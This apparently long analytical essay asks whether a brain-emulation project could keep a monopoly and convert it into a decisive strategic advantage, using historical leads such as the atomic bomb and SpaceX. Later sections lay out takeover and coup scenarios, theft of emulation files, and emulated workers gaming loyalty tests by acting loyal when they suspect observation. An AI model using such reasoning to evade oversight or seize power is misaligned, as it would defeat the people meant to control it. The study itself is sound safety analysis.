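SpaceX carried out half of the world's orbital launches in 2025. Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026) puts China's main state space company second with 68 launches, followed by Rocket Lab, which flies small rockets, with 18, and Russia's space agency with 17. SpaceX says its share by mass is larger, at more than 80 percent of all mass launched to orbit each year since 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

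SpaceX still made most of the world's launches in the first half of 2026. Other companies launched about 14 percent of satellites and other spacecraft in the first quarter, according to BryceTech's *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q1* (2026), and 31 percent in the second, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). One quarter is too short to show that SpaceX's lead is shrinking. In the second quarter, it carried about 491 of the 733 tonnes that went into orbit, or two thirds.

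SpaceX is its own largest customer, according to 2025 figures that the newsletter Charting the Rubicon took from the documents SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public.

| | Total | For SpaceX itself | For customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon launches | 165 | 122 | 43 |
| Tonnes to orbit | 2,213 | 1,901 | 312 |

The 312 tonnes for customers was about as much as the 338 tons that Aviation Week says China launched in total. Most of SpaceX's own launches carried satellites for Starlink, which had 10.3 million subscribers by March 2026. In 2025, SpaceX earned $11.4 billion from its connectivity business, mainly Starlink, but only about $4 billion from its space business, including launches and astronaut flights, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). SpaceX made more money by using its cheap launches than by selling them,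 and Shulman expected an emulation project to do much the same with its workers.

Starlink also makes it harder for rivals to catch up. SpaceX recovers and reuses the first stage of its rockets, which saves money only if the company flies often enough to cover the cost of developing and maintaining reusable rockets. Starlink guarantees more than a hundred flights a year. A European company with the same technology but only a few flights a year would save much less. *SpaceX IPO*, by the consultants Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026), concludes that customers are becoming more dependent on SpaceX and that competing is becoming harder.

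### Selling launches to competitors

SpaceX has sold launches to its competitors, but some have been reluctant to buy from it. Amazon is building an internet network to rival SpaceX's Starlink and did not want to depend on a competitor, so in 2022 it ordered up to 83 launches from ULA, Arianespace and Blue Origin and none from SpaceX. A pension fund that owned Amazon shares sued, arguing that the directors had not properly considered SpaceX, the cheapest and most reliable supplier. In December 2023, with the other companies' new rockets running late, Amazon bought three launches from SpaceX, which flew them between July and October 2025.

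Europe came to depend on an American rocket again after losing access to Soyuz in 2022 and retiring its Ariane 5 in 2023, before Ariane 6 was ready. The European Commission paid SpaceX €180 million to launch satellites for Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*. Fifty years earlier, the United States had used its rockets to stop a European satellite system from competing with one it dominated, by requiring Europe to treat its satellites as an experiment. Europe faced no such condition this time. Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, but European companies managed only seven launches in 2025.

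China is the strongest competitor outside the United States, with 93 launches in 2025 and 44 in the first half of 2026. American export rules keep most Western satellites off Chinese rockets, so China limits SpaceX's power over Western governments and companies much less than one would expect from those numbers. In the United States, Blue Origin landed the first stage of its large New Glenn rocket for the first time in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9.

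### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX can switch off Starlink service at any time. Launch providers do not normally have this power, because they lose control of a customer's satellite once it is in orbit.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX activated Starlink there within hours of a request from a Ukrainian minister, and Ukrainian troops soon relied on it for communications and drones. That September, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with explosive boats. Musk refused, saying that agreeing would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off existing coverage, then corrected the account. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance, which SpaceX denied.

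One company owner, Elon Musk, was making decisions that could affect the outcome of battles. He will probably keep that power after SpaceX sells shares to the public, since the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives each of his special shares ten votes and leaves him in control.

But the American government could have overruled Musk. He later said that American sanctions had prevented SpaceX from covering Crimea and that he would have turned on the service if the president had ordered it. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under a contract that gave it more say over how Ukraine could use the service. SpaceX also needs government licences for its launches and radio frequencies. In February 2026 it worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to let only registered terminals connect, in order to block those that Russian troops had obtained.

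The government also depends on SpaceX, so using this power could harm the government itself. In June 2025, President Donald Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. Trump did not carry out his threat either. The United States could have forced SpaceX to keep flying, but it had no quick way to replace the company.

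### What independence is worth to a customer

In December 1971, European governments agreed to use European rockets if these cost no more than 125 percent of the price of comparable foreign ones. If the United States refused to launch a satellite, they would pay whatever a European rocket cost, including its development. An American supplier could therefore have kept European business by being more than a fifth cheaper, but only if it agreed to launch the satellites.

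The United States took a middle course with Japan in 1969, when it agreed to license rocket technology but required Japan to get American permission before using the resulting rockets to launch other countries' satellites. Japan built several rockets under licence and did not fly a large one entirely of its own design until 1994. The licence probably delayed a competitor by giving Japan most of what it wanted, though Japanese engineers also learned from the American designs. A company that sells only launches, or only the labour of its emulations, reveals less of its technology than one that licenses its designs.

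Cheap launches best discourage customers from building their own rockets when those customers mainly want to save money. They did little to discourage France, which wanted missiles and political independence as well as satellites, and would probably have done even less to discourage China. Both were willing to pay for rockets that made no commercial sense.

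## Would an emulation monopoly last longer or shorter than these did?

The leads in the earlier cases lasted from four months to about 48 years, so they don't give a single estimate of how long an emulation monopoly would last. It would probably be short if the first project succeeded because computers had become powerful enough, since its rivals would be waiting for the same machines. It could last for years if the project had discovered something about the brain that nobody else knew. In either case, a thief with a copy of one emulation could end the monopoly within a month or two.

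| Lead | Length | What was scarce | What leaked | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | 49 months | Uranium, and plants to make bomb fuel | The design, and proof that a bomb would work | A Soviet crash programme |
| British reading of Enigma | About 5 years, with gaps | Codebreakers and their machines | Decrypted messages, to an ally | Germany's defeat |
| Crypto AG | About 48 years | Customers' trust | News reports of rigged machines | The CIA sold the company |
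| Public-key encryption at GCHQ | About 3½ years | Mathematicians working on the problem | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Academics rediscovered it |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Mathematicians working on the problem | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Academics rediscovered it |
| Soviet satellite launch | 4 months | Large rockets | Nothing the Americans needed | The Americans adapted an army missile |
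| American launches of Western communications satellites | Almost 15 years | Rockets that could reach a high orbit | Little | Europe built Ariane |
| United Launch Alliance | 8½ years | Rockets with military approval | Little | SpaceX, with early support from NASA |
| Russian flights for astronauts | Almost 9 years | Spacecraft fit to carry people | Little | SpaceX, with support from NASA |

Rivals caught up fastest when they already had most of what they needed, as the Americans did in 1957. Leads lasted longest when other countries did not know they were behind, as with Crypto AG, or could buy the service, as with space launches. An emulation project might prolong its lead in either way, by hiding its success or by renting out its emulations' work.

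### Six races between the superpowers

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) lists when countries first succeeded with six military and space technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two to succeed with each one.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
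| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

The Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested a limited version in 1953, nine months after the first American test. Bostrom's figure of 36 months apparently runs to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a design comparable to the American one.

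Three of the lags are four months or less and the other three are at least three years, so the average of 26 months is not typical of any of them. A rival's first success would end an emulation monopoly, but the two holders might then have the technology to themselves for a long time. China, the third country to launch an astronaut, did so 42 years after the superpowers.

These races are weak evidence about how long an emulation monopoly would last. Four of the six technologies depended on large rockets, so a country that was ahead in one had a head start in the other three. Both competitors were also rich and determined, which may not be true of an emulation project's rivals. Even if emulation were a random draw from the same set, its lag would have a two in seven chance of being shorter than all six or longer than all six, because each of the seven lags is equally likely to be the shortest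 or the longest.

Bostrom's choice of cases also affects the lags, because he picked technologies that the superpowers considered important, and the loser of each race was trying hard to catch up. Older monopolies lasted much longer. China was the only producer of silk for over two thousand years. Bostrom thinks knowledge now spreads much faster, but he doubts that lags will disappear, since some projects will always have better staff or luckier ideas.

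### What a rival would learn from the first success

Rivals would probably learn even more from a working emulation than Stalin learned from Hiroshima. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a central open question how much biological detail an emulation needs. Researchers do not know, for instance, how much depends on particular proteins or on glial cells, which support and regulate neurons. After the first success, rivals would know that some affordable level of detail was enough. If they also found out how many chips the project was using, they could roughly guess the level and stop funding research into the others.

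Rivals would learn none of this if the project kept its success secret. Bostrom thinks governments could watch an emulation project more easily than most AI research, because it would need so much equipment. He also expects visible advances before the final breakthrough. But that depends on which part of the problem researchers solve last.

### The last missing requirement

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) simulates 100,000 possible histories of the field. For each history, it randomly sets how much detail an emulation needs, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and how much the project can spend on computers, between $1 million and $1 billion. It also sets dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience, which here means the ability to turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrives once computing power, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

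In a fifth of the histories, computers never became good enough. In half of the others, emulation arrived by 2064.

| What came last | Share of histories | Share with other data on computing prices | Emulations that $1 million could run at first | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Between 0.001 and 1 | Plenty of warning |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions | Many copies of a few people |
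| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions | Possibly no warning |

Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses, and the shares changed greatly when he used other price data. The model is more useful for showing how differently the three situations would turn out.

If computing power were the last requirement to be met, everyone could see emulation coming. Researchers would already have emulated small animals and would know how to emulate a person, but nobody could afford the computers. The richest project would go first and spend its whole budget on running one emulation. If prices halved every two years, a rival with the same budget could follow immediately, one with half the budget two years later, and one with a tenth about six and a half years later. A company could therefore stay ahead of smaller companies for years, but a large government could catch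 up by spending more.

If neuroscience were the last obstacle to emulation, the project that solved it might be the only one able to use the cheap hardware already available. It could run many emulations from the start, or run a few very fast. Rivals might have no warning, because the field could seem stuck until someone succeeded. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the scenarios with billions of emulations, which require the brain to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough to come very late.

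Evidence since 2014 makes neuroscience look more likely to be the last requirement met than Sandberg's main result suggests. Schons points out that 1980s computers were powerful enough to simulate the worm whose 300 or so neurons scientists had mapped by 1986. Forty years later, researchers still have no good emulation of that worm, mainly because they lack the recordings needed to set the model's parameters. If one human emulation needs about 20,000 AI chips, several companies already own enough. The hardware for a first human emulation may therefore exist decades before the science does, although there isn't yet enough hardware for a large workforce of emulations.

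Secret discoveries made in cryptography in the 1970s stayed secret for 3½ to 16 years, but in 2026 two AI companies found weaknesses in current cryptography within months of each other. Few people work on brain emulation, so rediscovering a project's main idea might take years without help from AI, but one employee could take the idea to a competitor. Bostrom notes that a rival following a different approach might still need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely.

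### Scanning a human brain

A rival with the right neuroscience would still need a scan, and scanning is slow physical work. The table gives rough estimates from 2026 for the three main options. A microscope-year is one microscope running for a year. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses.

| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Approximate cost |
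|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy with current equipment | 900,000 | No good estimate |
| Expansion microscopy with faster microscopes | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The cheapest option does not exist yet. Its microscopes are fast enough today only at a resolution too low to trace every neuron, so someone would have to combine that speed with the best tissue preparation. Scaling up from the mouse, Schons estimates a higher cost of about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram and tens of billions for each one after it. The later ones cost less because the project would already have its microscopes. That would help the leader scan more experts, but a rival would have to buy its own microscopes.

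To finish in a year with the cheapest method, a project would need about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to prepare the tissue. They would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and each block would take four or five days to process, mostly waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in. Finishing in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes. More equipment could not bring the time below several weeks, because the chemistry takes that long.

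The world makes only a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year, so a rival would have to build a factory or persuade manufacturers to expand. If a rival started when the leader announced its success, and needed a year to get the microscopes, three months to test the process on a mouse and another year to scan a human brain, it would finish 27 months behind. A rival that already had microscopes and had tested them might be only a few months behind.

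The leader could not control the supply of microscopes as tightly as the United States and Britain controlled uranium. The faster machines consist mainly of lasers, cameras and moving stages, which many firms could make. Practical skill might be a better barrier, since Schons says much of the laboratory work depends on knowledge that takes years of practice to acquire. Advanced AI could help a rival with the neuroscience and with tracing neurons, but the rival would still need at least six months for the physical work.

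### Stealing an emulation

A thief who stole an emulation could skip the neuroscience and the scan. Soviet spies obtained a detailed design for the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and train engineers. A stolen emulation would already be a trained worker, and the thief could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. If the person scanned had helped build the project, the copies would also remember how it worked. They might refuse to cooperate, but the thief could restart them from the stolen file and try a different approach each time.

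The main protection against theft is the size of the file, which might be about 4 petabytes if the project kept every synapse. Copying it would take 37 days at 10 gigabits a second and less than four days at 100. If the project limited its connection to 1 gigabit a second, copying would take about a year, and its guards would have a good chance of noticing. AI models are much easier to steal. One with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second.

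An employee inside the building could copy the file onto drives instead of sending it over the network. Manufacturers already sell 122-terabyte drives, and 33 of them could store the whole file.

The thief would then need thousands of chips in one place. A botnet, a large group of hijacked computers, would be too slow, because the chips must exchange signals every tenth of a millisecond. A message takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres, so an emulation spread over that distance would run at least a hundred times slower than a person. Only a government, a large company or someone able to take over a data centre could make good use of the file, but those are the rivals a sole project would worry about most.

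Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, and safer still with open development, in which researchers publish their methods and code. If computing power is easy to steal, emulation would be more likely to upset the balance between countries, and openness could make that worse. They tentatively favour open development because some arguments suggest that defenders can keep their computers secure.

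A sole project that can keep its computers secure can keep its monopoly, but sharing the technology would then also be relatively safe. Without that security, secrecy will not protect the monopoly for long.

In AI, a lead can be short when rivals have similar chips and methods. In late 2026, the best downloadable models were only months behind the best closed models on public sale. The real gap is wider, because companies also have stronger unreleased models. Some developers catch up by training their models on a stronger model's answers. A rival that did this with an emulation's answers would get only a simulation, though a good simulation might be enough for its purposes.

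### Lead and conversion time

A lead is long enough if the holder can turn it into irresistible power before a rival can stop it. The American lead of 49 months was too short. The United States probably needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, so it would have had to make eight a month from the start. At its 1949 rate of ten a month, it could have made them in 39 months, but it spent most of the monopoly getting to that rate, so building them took about six years.

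However, the Soviet Union did not have an arsenal as soon as it tested its first bomb. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* extends the American window to the mid-1950s, and by that measure there were a few years when the United States did have enough bombs. An emulation project might also keep its advantage for a while after a rival's first success, since the rival's first emulation would be one slow, expensive worker.

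The project would probably need a long conversion time if its opponents had nuclear weapons. Even brilliant engineers would have to test a new weapon, and the armed forces would have to learn to use it. The project would also have to stop the victim from firing back, for example by finding every missile submarine. pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives two to five years for an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, counted from when the attacker has a sufficient lead in AI. Only three of the lags in Bostrom's table were longer than two years, and none was longer than five.

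Fast emulations would help less than one might expect. If a project had a six-month lead and its emulations thought five times faster than people, they would have the equivalent of two and a half years to think, but factories, chip plants and test ranges would still have only six months. If human engineers would take two years to develop a weapon and spend a fraction f of that time thinking, the emulations would take 24 × (f/5 + 1 − f) months.

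| Share of the work that is thinking | Time the emulations would need |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.4 months |
| 80% | 8.6 months |
| 95% | 5.8 months |
| 100% | 4.8 months |

The project would finish in time only if thinking made up at least 94 percent of the work, which rules out most weapons. A modern chip plant needs about three months to turn a design into finished chips, so the emulations could try only two versions in six months. A new plant would take years to build. Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, because an attacker needs only computers. Six months might be enough to find flaws in a rival's networks and sabotage the rival's emulation project, which would extend the lead.

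Rivals could also end the project's lead through sabotage, without catching up. pimpale notes that today's leading AI projects are vulnerable to both cyberattack and physical attack, and that countries would have a strong reason to strike if they believed a decisive advantage was possible. An emulation project with thousands of microscopes and a huge data centre would be hard to hide and easy to damage.

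### Can a short lead be decisive?

Bostrom gives an example in which a six-month lead is enough. An AI project takes nine months to reach a turning point, where it contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, and another three months to become far more intelligent than people. A rival that started six months later reaches the turning point three months after the leader has finished. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) raises the difficulty that most of the improvement before the turning point comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving about as fast.

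Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a short lead could give one project a decisive strategic advantage even if progress is smooth. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. In the 1850s, for instance, iron steamships made the best existing fleets obsolete within a decade. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster than it did in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Kokotajlo puts the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

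The leader could stay ahead without making most of the discoveries, because it could use all published research while keeping its own secret. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, and the leader makes another 12 that it keeps secret while its nearest rival does the same with 10. After five years, the leader can use 5,060 discoveries and the rival 5,050. The leader has made only about 1 percent of all the discoveries, but its advantage grows by two each year.

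Kokotajlo doubts that spies would become 10 or 100 times more effective just because research did. Rich backers can support a project for years, so it does not have to sell anything that rivals could copy. Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad and failed, but he thinks secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from one project.

The argument has two weak points. In the example, the leader is ahead by 10 discoveries out of 5,000, which is far less than 30 years of progress. To produce a lead that large, hoarding would have to speed up the leader's later research greatly, as Kokotajlo expects. He also says that a six-month lead would be worth 15 to 150 years at the old pace, but progress 10 to 100 times faster would make it worth only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would be worth 30 years only if progress were 60 times faster. If emulations sped up progress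 only by thinking five times faster, a project would need a six-year lead, longer than any in Bostrom's table. Large numbers of emulations could speed up progress further, but not physical work.

In the same reading guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technology usually spreads before a small group can use it to take control. A small group does less research than the rest of the world unless its technology makes up for its size, and it can usually earn more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. In a war it might refuse to sell, but then its opponents would share their own technology until only a few large alliances were left. He estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world.

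A 10,000-fold productivity advantage would be very hard for an emulation project to reach. If an emulated engineer cost $2 an hour and a human one cost $200, the project would be 100 times more productive. To be 10,000 times more productive, it would have to run an engineer for two cents an hour, enough at current prices to rent a hundredth of one AI chip. A reader of the guide objected that a project needs only to defeat the world's armies, not to outproduce everyone. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would probably seize a company's assets before it grew strong enough to take theirs.

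Christiano's account is more convincing because early emulations would be expensive. Kokotajlo's would become more plausible if one project cut its running costs by a factor of thousands before anyone else had a working emulation.

The two also disagree about whether rivals would combine. Kokotajlo thinks they would find it hard to pool research, because much of it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Emulation would remove much of that difficulty, since an alliance that had one good emulated researcher could send copies to every member. But governments might not share so freely. In 1946 the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped it build the bomb.

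## Would what restrained past monopolists restrain an emulation project?

Most of what restrained earlier monopolists would also restrain an emulation project at first, because it would have few emulations and its opponents might have nuclear weapons. The need for other people's cooperation is the restraint most likely to fail later, because a leader who could fill the important posts with copies of a few trusted people would no longer have to persuade thousands of officials and soldiers.

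### Bostrom's reasons for holding back

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists reasons why a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to create a singleton. He was contrasting people with a superintelligent AI, which he thought would have fewer inhibitions. An emulation project falls between the two, since it would consist of human minds but could make them unusually alike.

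People usually refuse gambles in which they could lose everything. Few would stake all their money on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. Both gambles break even on average, but each extra dollar or province matters less to its owner than the one before.

Suppose a project has a share w of the world's wealth. An attempt at world domination would give it everything with probability p and otherwise leave it with nothing. If the project values wealth in proportion to the amount, it gains by trying whenever p is greater than w. If it values wealth by the square root of the amount, it gains by trying only when p is greater than √w.

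| Share of the world's wealth it already has | Chance of success needed if returns don't diminish | Chance needed with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |

A project that was already rich would therefore need much better odds than a struggling one before taking a risk. Copying would not remove this caution, because an emulation would have the same attitude to risk as the original person. But the owner could choose to scan people who are more willing to take risks.

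Returns might also diminish more slowly for people who can live as software for as long as they can pay for the hardware. In the comments on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, Miller compared them to ten people on an island with limited food, each of whom could live longer by killing the others. Shulman replied that a secure ruling group might well keep the world's future resources for itself if that made its members a million times better off. He thought a group with good intentions could drift into this over time.

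Many people also follow rules instead of calculating what would benefit them most. An official may refuse an illegal order whatever the consequences, and a copy of that official would start with the same principles. However, the owner could restore the copy to its earlier state and try another argument. If each new argument had a 10 percent chance of persuading it, the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts would be 88 percent. The owner could then make more copies of the version that agreed.

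Bostrom expects leaders to hesitate when an action is irreversible and has no precedent, because even successful revolutions often disappoint the people who led them. Copies of an emulation could study a plan longer than human advisers could, but they would tend to make the same mistakes as one another. If ten independent advisers each had a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw, all ten would miss it about once in ten million cases. Ten copies of one adviser might all miss it one time in five, so a leader who counted their agreement as ten independent opinions would be far too confident.

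Conspirators also have to worry about each other. In Bostrom's example, sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Since anyone might be shut out in a later round, everyone has a reason to keep to the existing rules.

Copies with the same aims would have less to fear from one another. Shulman argues that even a selfish person would want their future copies to care about each other equally, because the person cares equally about all of them. Hanson was doubtful and asked, "Ever watch twins fight?" The project's human owners and engineers would still have reason to fear one another, because whoever controlled the computers could shut out the rest.

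### Capacity, retaliation and secrecy

The United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union with 13 bombs, and a project with 20 emulations would be similarly weak. But a shortage of emulations could end much faster than the shortage of bombs did. If the project found a way to run each emulation on a tenth of the chips, it could immediately run ten times as many. It could also move emulations from commercial work to weapons research without building anything, so outsiders could not judge its strength from the work it was selling.

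Fear of what the Soviet army would do to Western Europe restrained the United States, and fear of nuclear weapons would restrain many emulation projects. Shulman thinks copied emulations might fear them less. He imagines a country that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its inhabitants in the retaliation. If they were ordinary people, each would face a 90 percent chance of death. Emulations that accepted deletion might see these deaths as a temporary loss of staff, whom they could replace after building new computers with the spoils of war.

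This probably exaggerates how bold a real project would be. Saved files might survive in a bunker, but nobody could run them without thousands of chips, and a nuclear war could easily destroy the few factories that make those. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that most emulations in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* live in a few giant cities, which a few large bombs could wipe out. An early project with one data centre would be an even easier target. The leader deciding whether to go to war would also probably still have a human body and family.

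British commanders passed up targets to protect the Enigma secret, and a hidden emulation project would have a similar reason to avoid conspicuous uses of its workers. It might have to avoid fewer uses today than people once expected, because it could sell its emulations' work openly and say that AI had produced it. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman suggested that a project could prove its success to a backer anonymously by having a very fast emulation write an original text on any subject as soon as the backer asked. This would no longer work as proof in 2026, because any AI chatbot can do it.

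Loyal staff would also make a secret easier to keep. Shulman pointed out that the Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported communism, but was better at keeping them from the Nazis.

### The need for cooperation

To attack the Soviet Union, Truman would have needed aircrews, bomb assemblers, British airfields and a public willing to put up with another war. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this kind of restraint. Their online summary, *AI-enabled coups*, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and a large workforce to keep the economy going. If AI systems could do all this, one person might be able to seize power, even in an established democracy.

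Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the systems most useful for a coup. A sole emulation project would have exclusive access to emulations by definition. But while developers can train an AI to be loyal, an emulation would inherit its loyalties from the person it was copied from, so the project would have to find people who were already loyal and copy them.

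Copying would remove much of the variety that makes large organisations hard to misuse. Suppose one person in a hundred would expose a planned coup whatever the consequences. A staff of 1,000 people would include about ten such people, and almost certainly at least one. If the staff were 1,000 copies of one person, there would be a 99 percent chance that none would expose the plan and a 1 percent chance that all would. The project could reduce that 1 percent further by choosing carefully whom to copy.

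This uniformity would also make it disastrous to copy the wrong person. If the Manhattan Project had been able to copy a physicist and had chosen Klaus Fuchs, it would have filled its laboratories with Soviet spies. A project could limit the damage by copying ten people instead of one, but it would then have about a 10 percent chance of including someone who would expose the coup.

Even carefully chosen copies would have consciences and tempers. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected emulations to resent exploitation as other people do, and warned that they might all slowly go insane in the same way. He thought it unrealistic that a large population of fast, clever emulations would let humans buy and sell them for more than a week. Hanson also doubted that emulations would be obedient. He argued that a project seeking profit would scan sane people with well-paid skills, few of whom would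 be fanatically loyal, and that learning how to change human nature would take time.

Shulman replied that a company could scan the chief executive's close friends and relatives, then test whether they were still loyal as emulations. He thought they would stick together for a while if they believed that uncontrolled competition between emulations would be catastrophic. That is plausible for a small group with a limited aim, but less so for friends who discover that their work is helping one of them become a dictator.

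The project might not need its emulations to know what they were working on. Everything an emulation saw and heard would come through the owner's computers, so the owner could tell each copy that it was planning a defensive exercise, then restore it to its saved state before it became suspicious. Manhattan Project workers often did not know what they were making either, but they could go home and read a newspaper. Emulations would have one defence. If they knew that their owner staged temptations to test their loyalty, they could behave loyally whenever they suspected a test, which would make the tests less reliable. Shulman hoped to check loyalty by inspecting the running software, but nobody knows how to identify a political opinion from neural activity.

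Early emulations would also be too few to replace most of the people a government needs. Even with every AI chip in the world in 2026, a project could do the work of only about ten thousand people, roughly the staff of Bletchley Park at the end of the Second World War. The American armed forces still had about 1.5 million members in 1947, after sending most of their soldiers home.

An emulation project would also need people to guard the data centre, replace broken chips and keep the power on, and any of them could sabotage it. Shulman mentioned human helpers wearing cameras, microphones and remote-controlled bombs, but people working under those conditions would have a strong reason to look for a way to switch off the computers. Good robots could replace them, but by then AI would probably be controlling the robots, so AI would have done more than emulation to free the leader from needing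 people.

However, a leader might not need many copies. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. A few hundred trusted copies could pass on orders, run communications and watch the AI systems that did most of the work. This early use should worry people most, because it depends more on loyalty than on numbers.

The emulations' legal position would also matter. Hanson said he preferred free emulations that rent or borrow their bodies. If emulations could resign, talk to outsiders and refuse to be restored to an earlier state, their owner would need their consent much as an employer needs its staff's consent.

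### Law, customers and conscience

Civilian control worked in the 1940s because officers obeyed the law even when they disagreed with Truman. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that this control would survive superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. If such a system could defeat foreign armies, the company, project leader or security officials who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. A court could order them to stop but would have trouble enforcing the order.

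The same could happen with a large emulated workforce. A government could reduce the danger by dividing control, as the United States did when a civilian agency held the bombs and the air force held the planes. One agency could keep the saved files and another the computers, so that neither could start an emulation alone. But this would not work if copies of the same person ran both agencies.

SpaceX launches its competitors' satellites because that makes money, and Hanson expected self-interest to discourage the owners of emulations from harming other people. Shulman objected that owners benefit from others only while those people have something to offer. If emulations could do every job for less than a human needs to live on, a ruthless owner would gain little from trading with humans or taxing them. Emulations that cost $40,000 an hour would be nowhere near that point. An early project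 would also badly need outside money, so the need for income would probably restrain it for longer than Shulman's argument suggests.

Moral aversion to atomic war helped restrain Truman, but an emulation project might have less violent options, such as sabotaging a rival's computers, which would trouble most leaders less than bombing its cities. Bostrom thinks a first strike would be far more tempting to a country advanced enough to disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone. A country with an even greater lead might not need threats, because it could use propaganda to persuade most people elsewhere to disarm. Bostrom is not sure there would be a good moral objection to doing this to set up a fair world government, though people who later realised how they had been persuaded might well have one.

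Scruples might affect the project more while it is still developing the technology. When Hanson described developers making emulations cheaper by trial and error, Yudkowsky replied that an economist should at least mention when a company's plan involves torture and murder. Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical in experimenting on a willing volunteer. If developers disagree as strongly as these two did, the ones with fewer scruples will probably make cheap emulations sooner.

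### A state or a company?

In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood emulation would leave it in private hands. Hanson expected companies to sell emulations' labour because the revenue would be "irresistible". Shulman replied that executives would have less reason to want the money if they expected emulations to upset the economic system that let executives spend it.

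Governments have owned some powerful technologies and left others to private companies. The United States owned its atomic bombs from the start, but it let SpaceX, a private company, become its main launch provider. In late 2026, American AI companies still decided for themselves what to train and when. Nationalisation therefore looks less automatic than Shulman thought, at least while a technology is mainly a business. Governments might also act late. Bostrom suggests that official rigidity, industry lobbying or academic distaste for the subject could keep them from seeing what was coming.

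An emulation monopoly would be more dangerous if a state held it than if a company did. A state could seize chips, punish leaks and threaten attackers with nuclear retaliation, and it would not need customers. Voters, allies and independent courts might restrain a democracy, but a dictator would have less to fear from them. A company would depend on lenders, suppliers and its government's permission, though its owner might make important decisions almost alone, as Musk did over Starlink in Ukraine.

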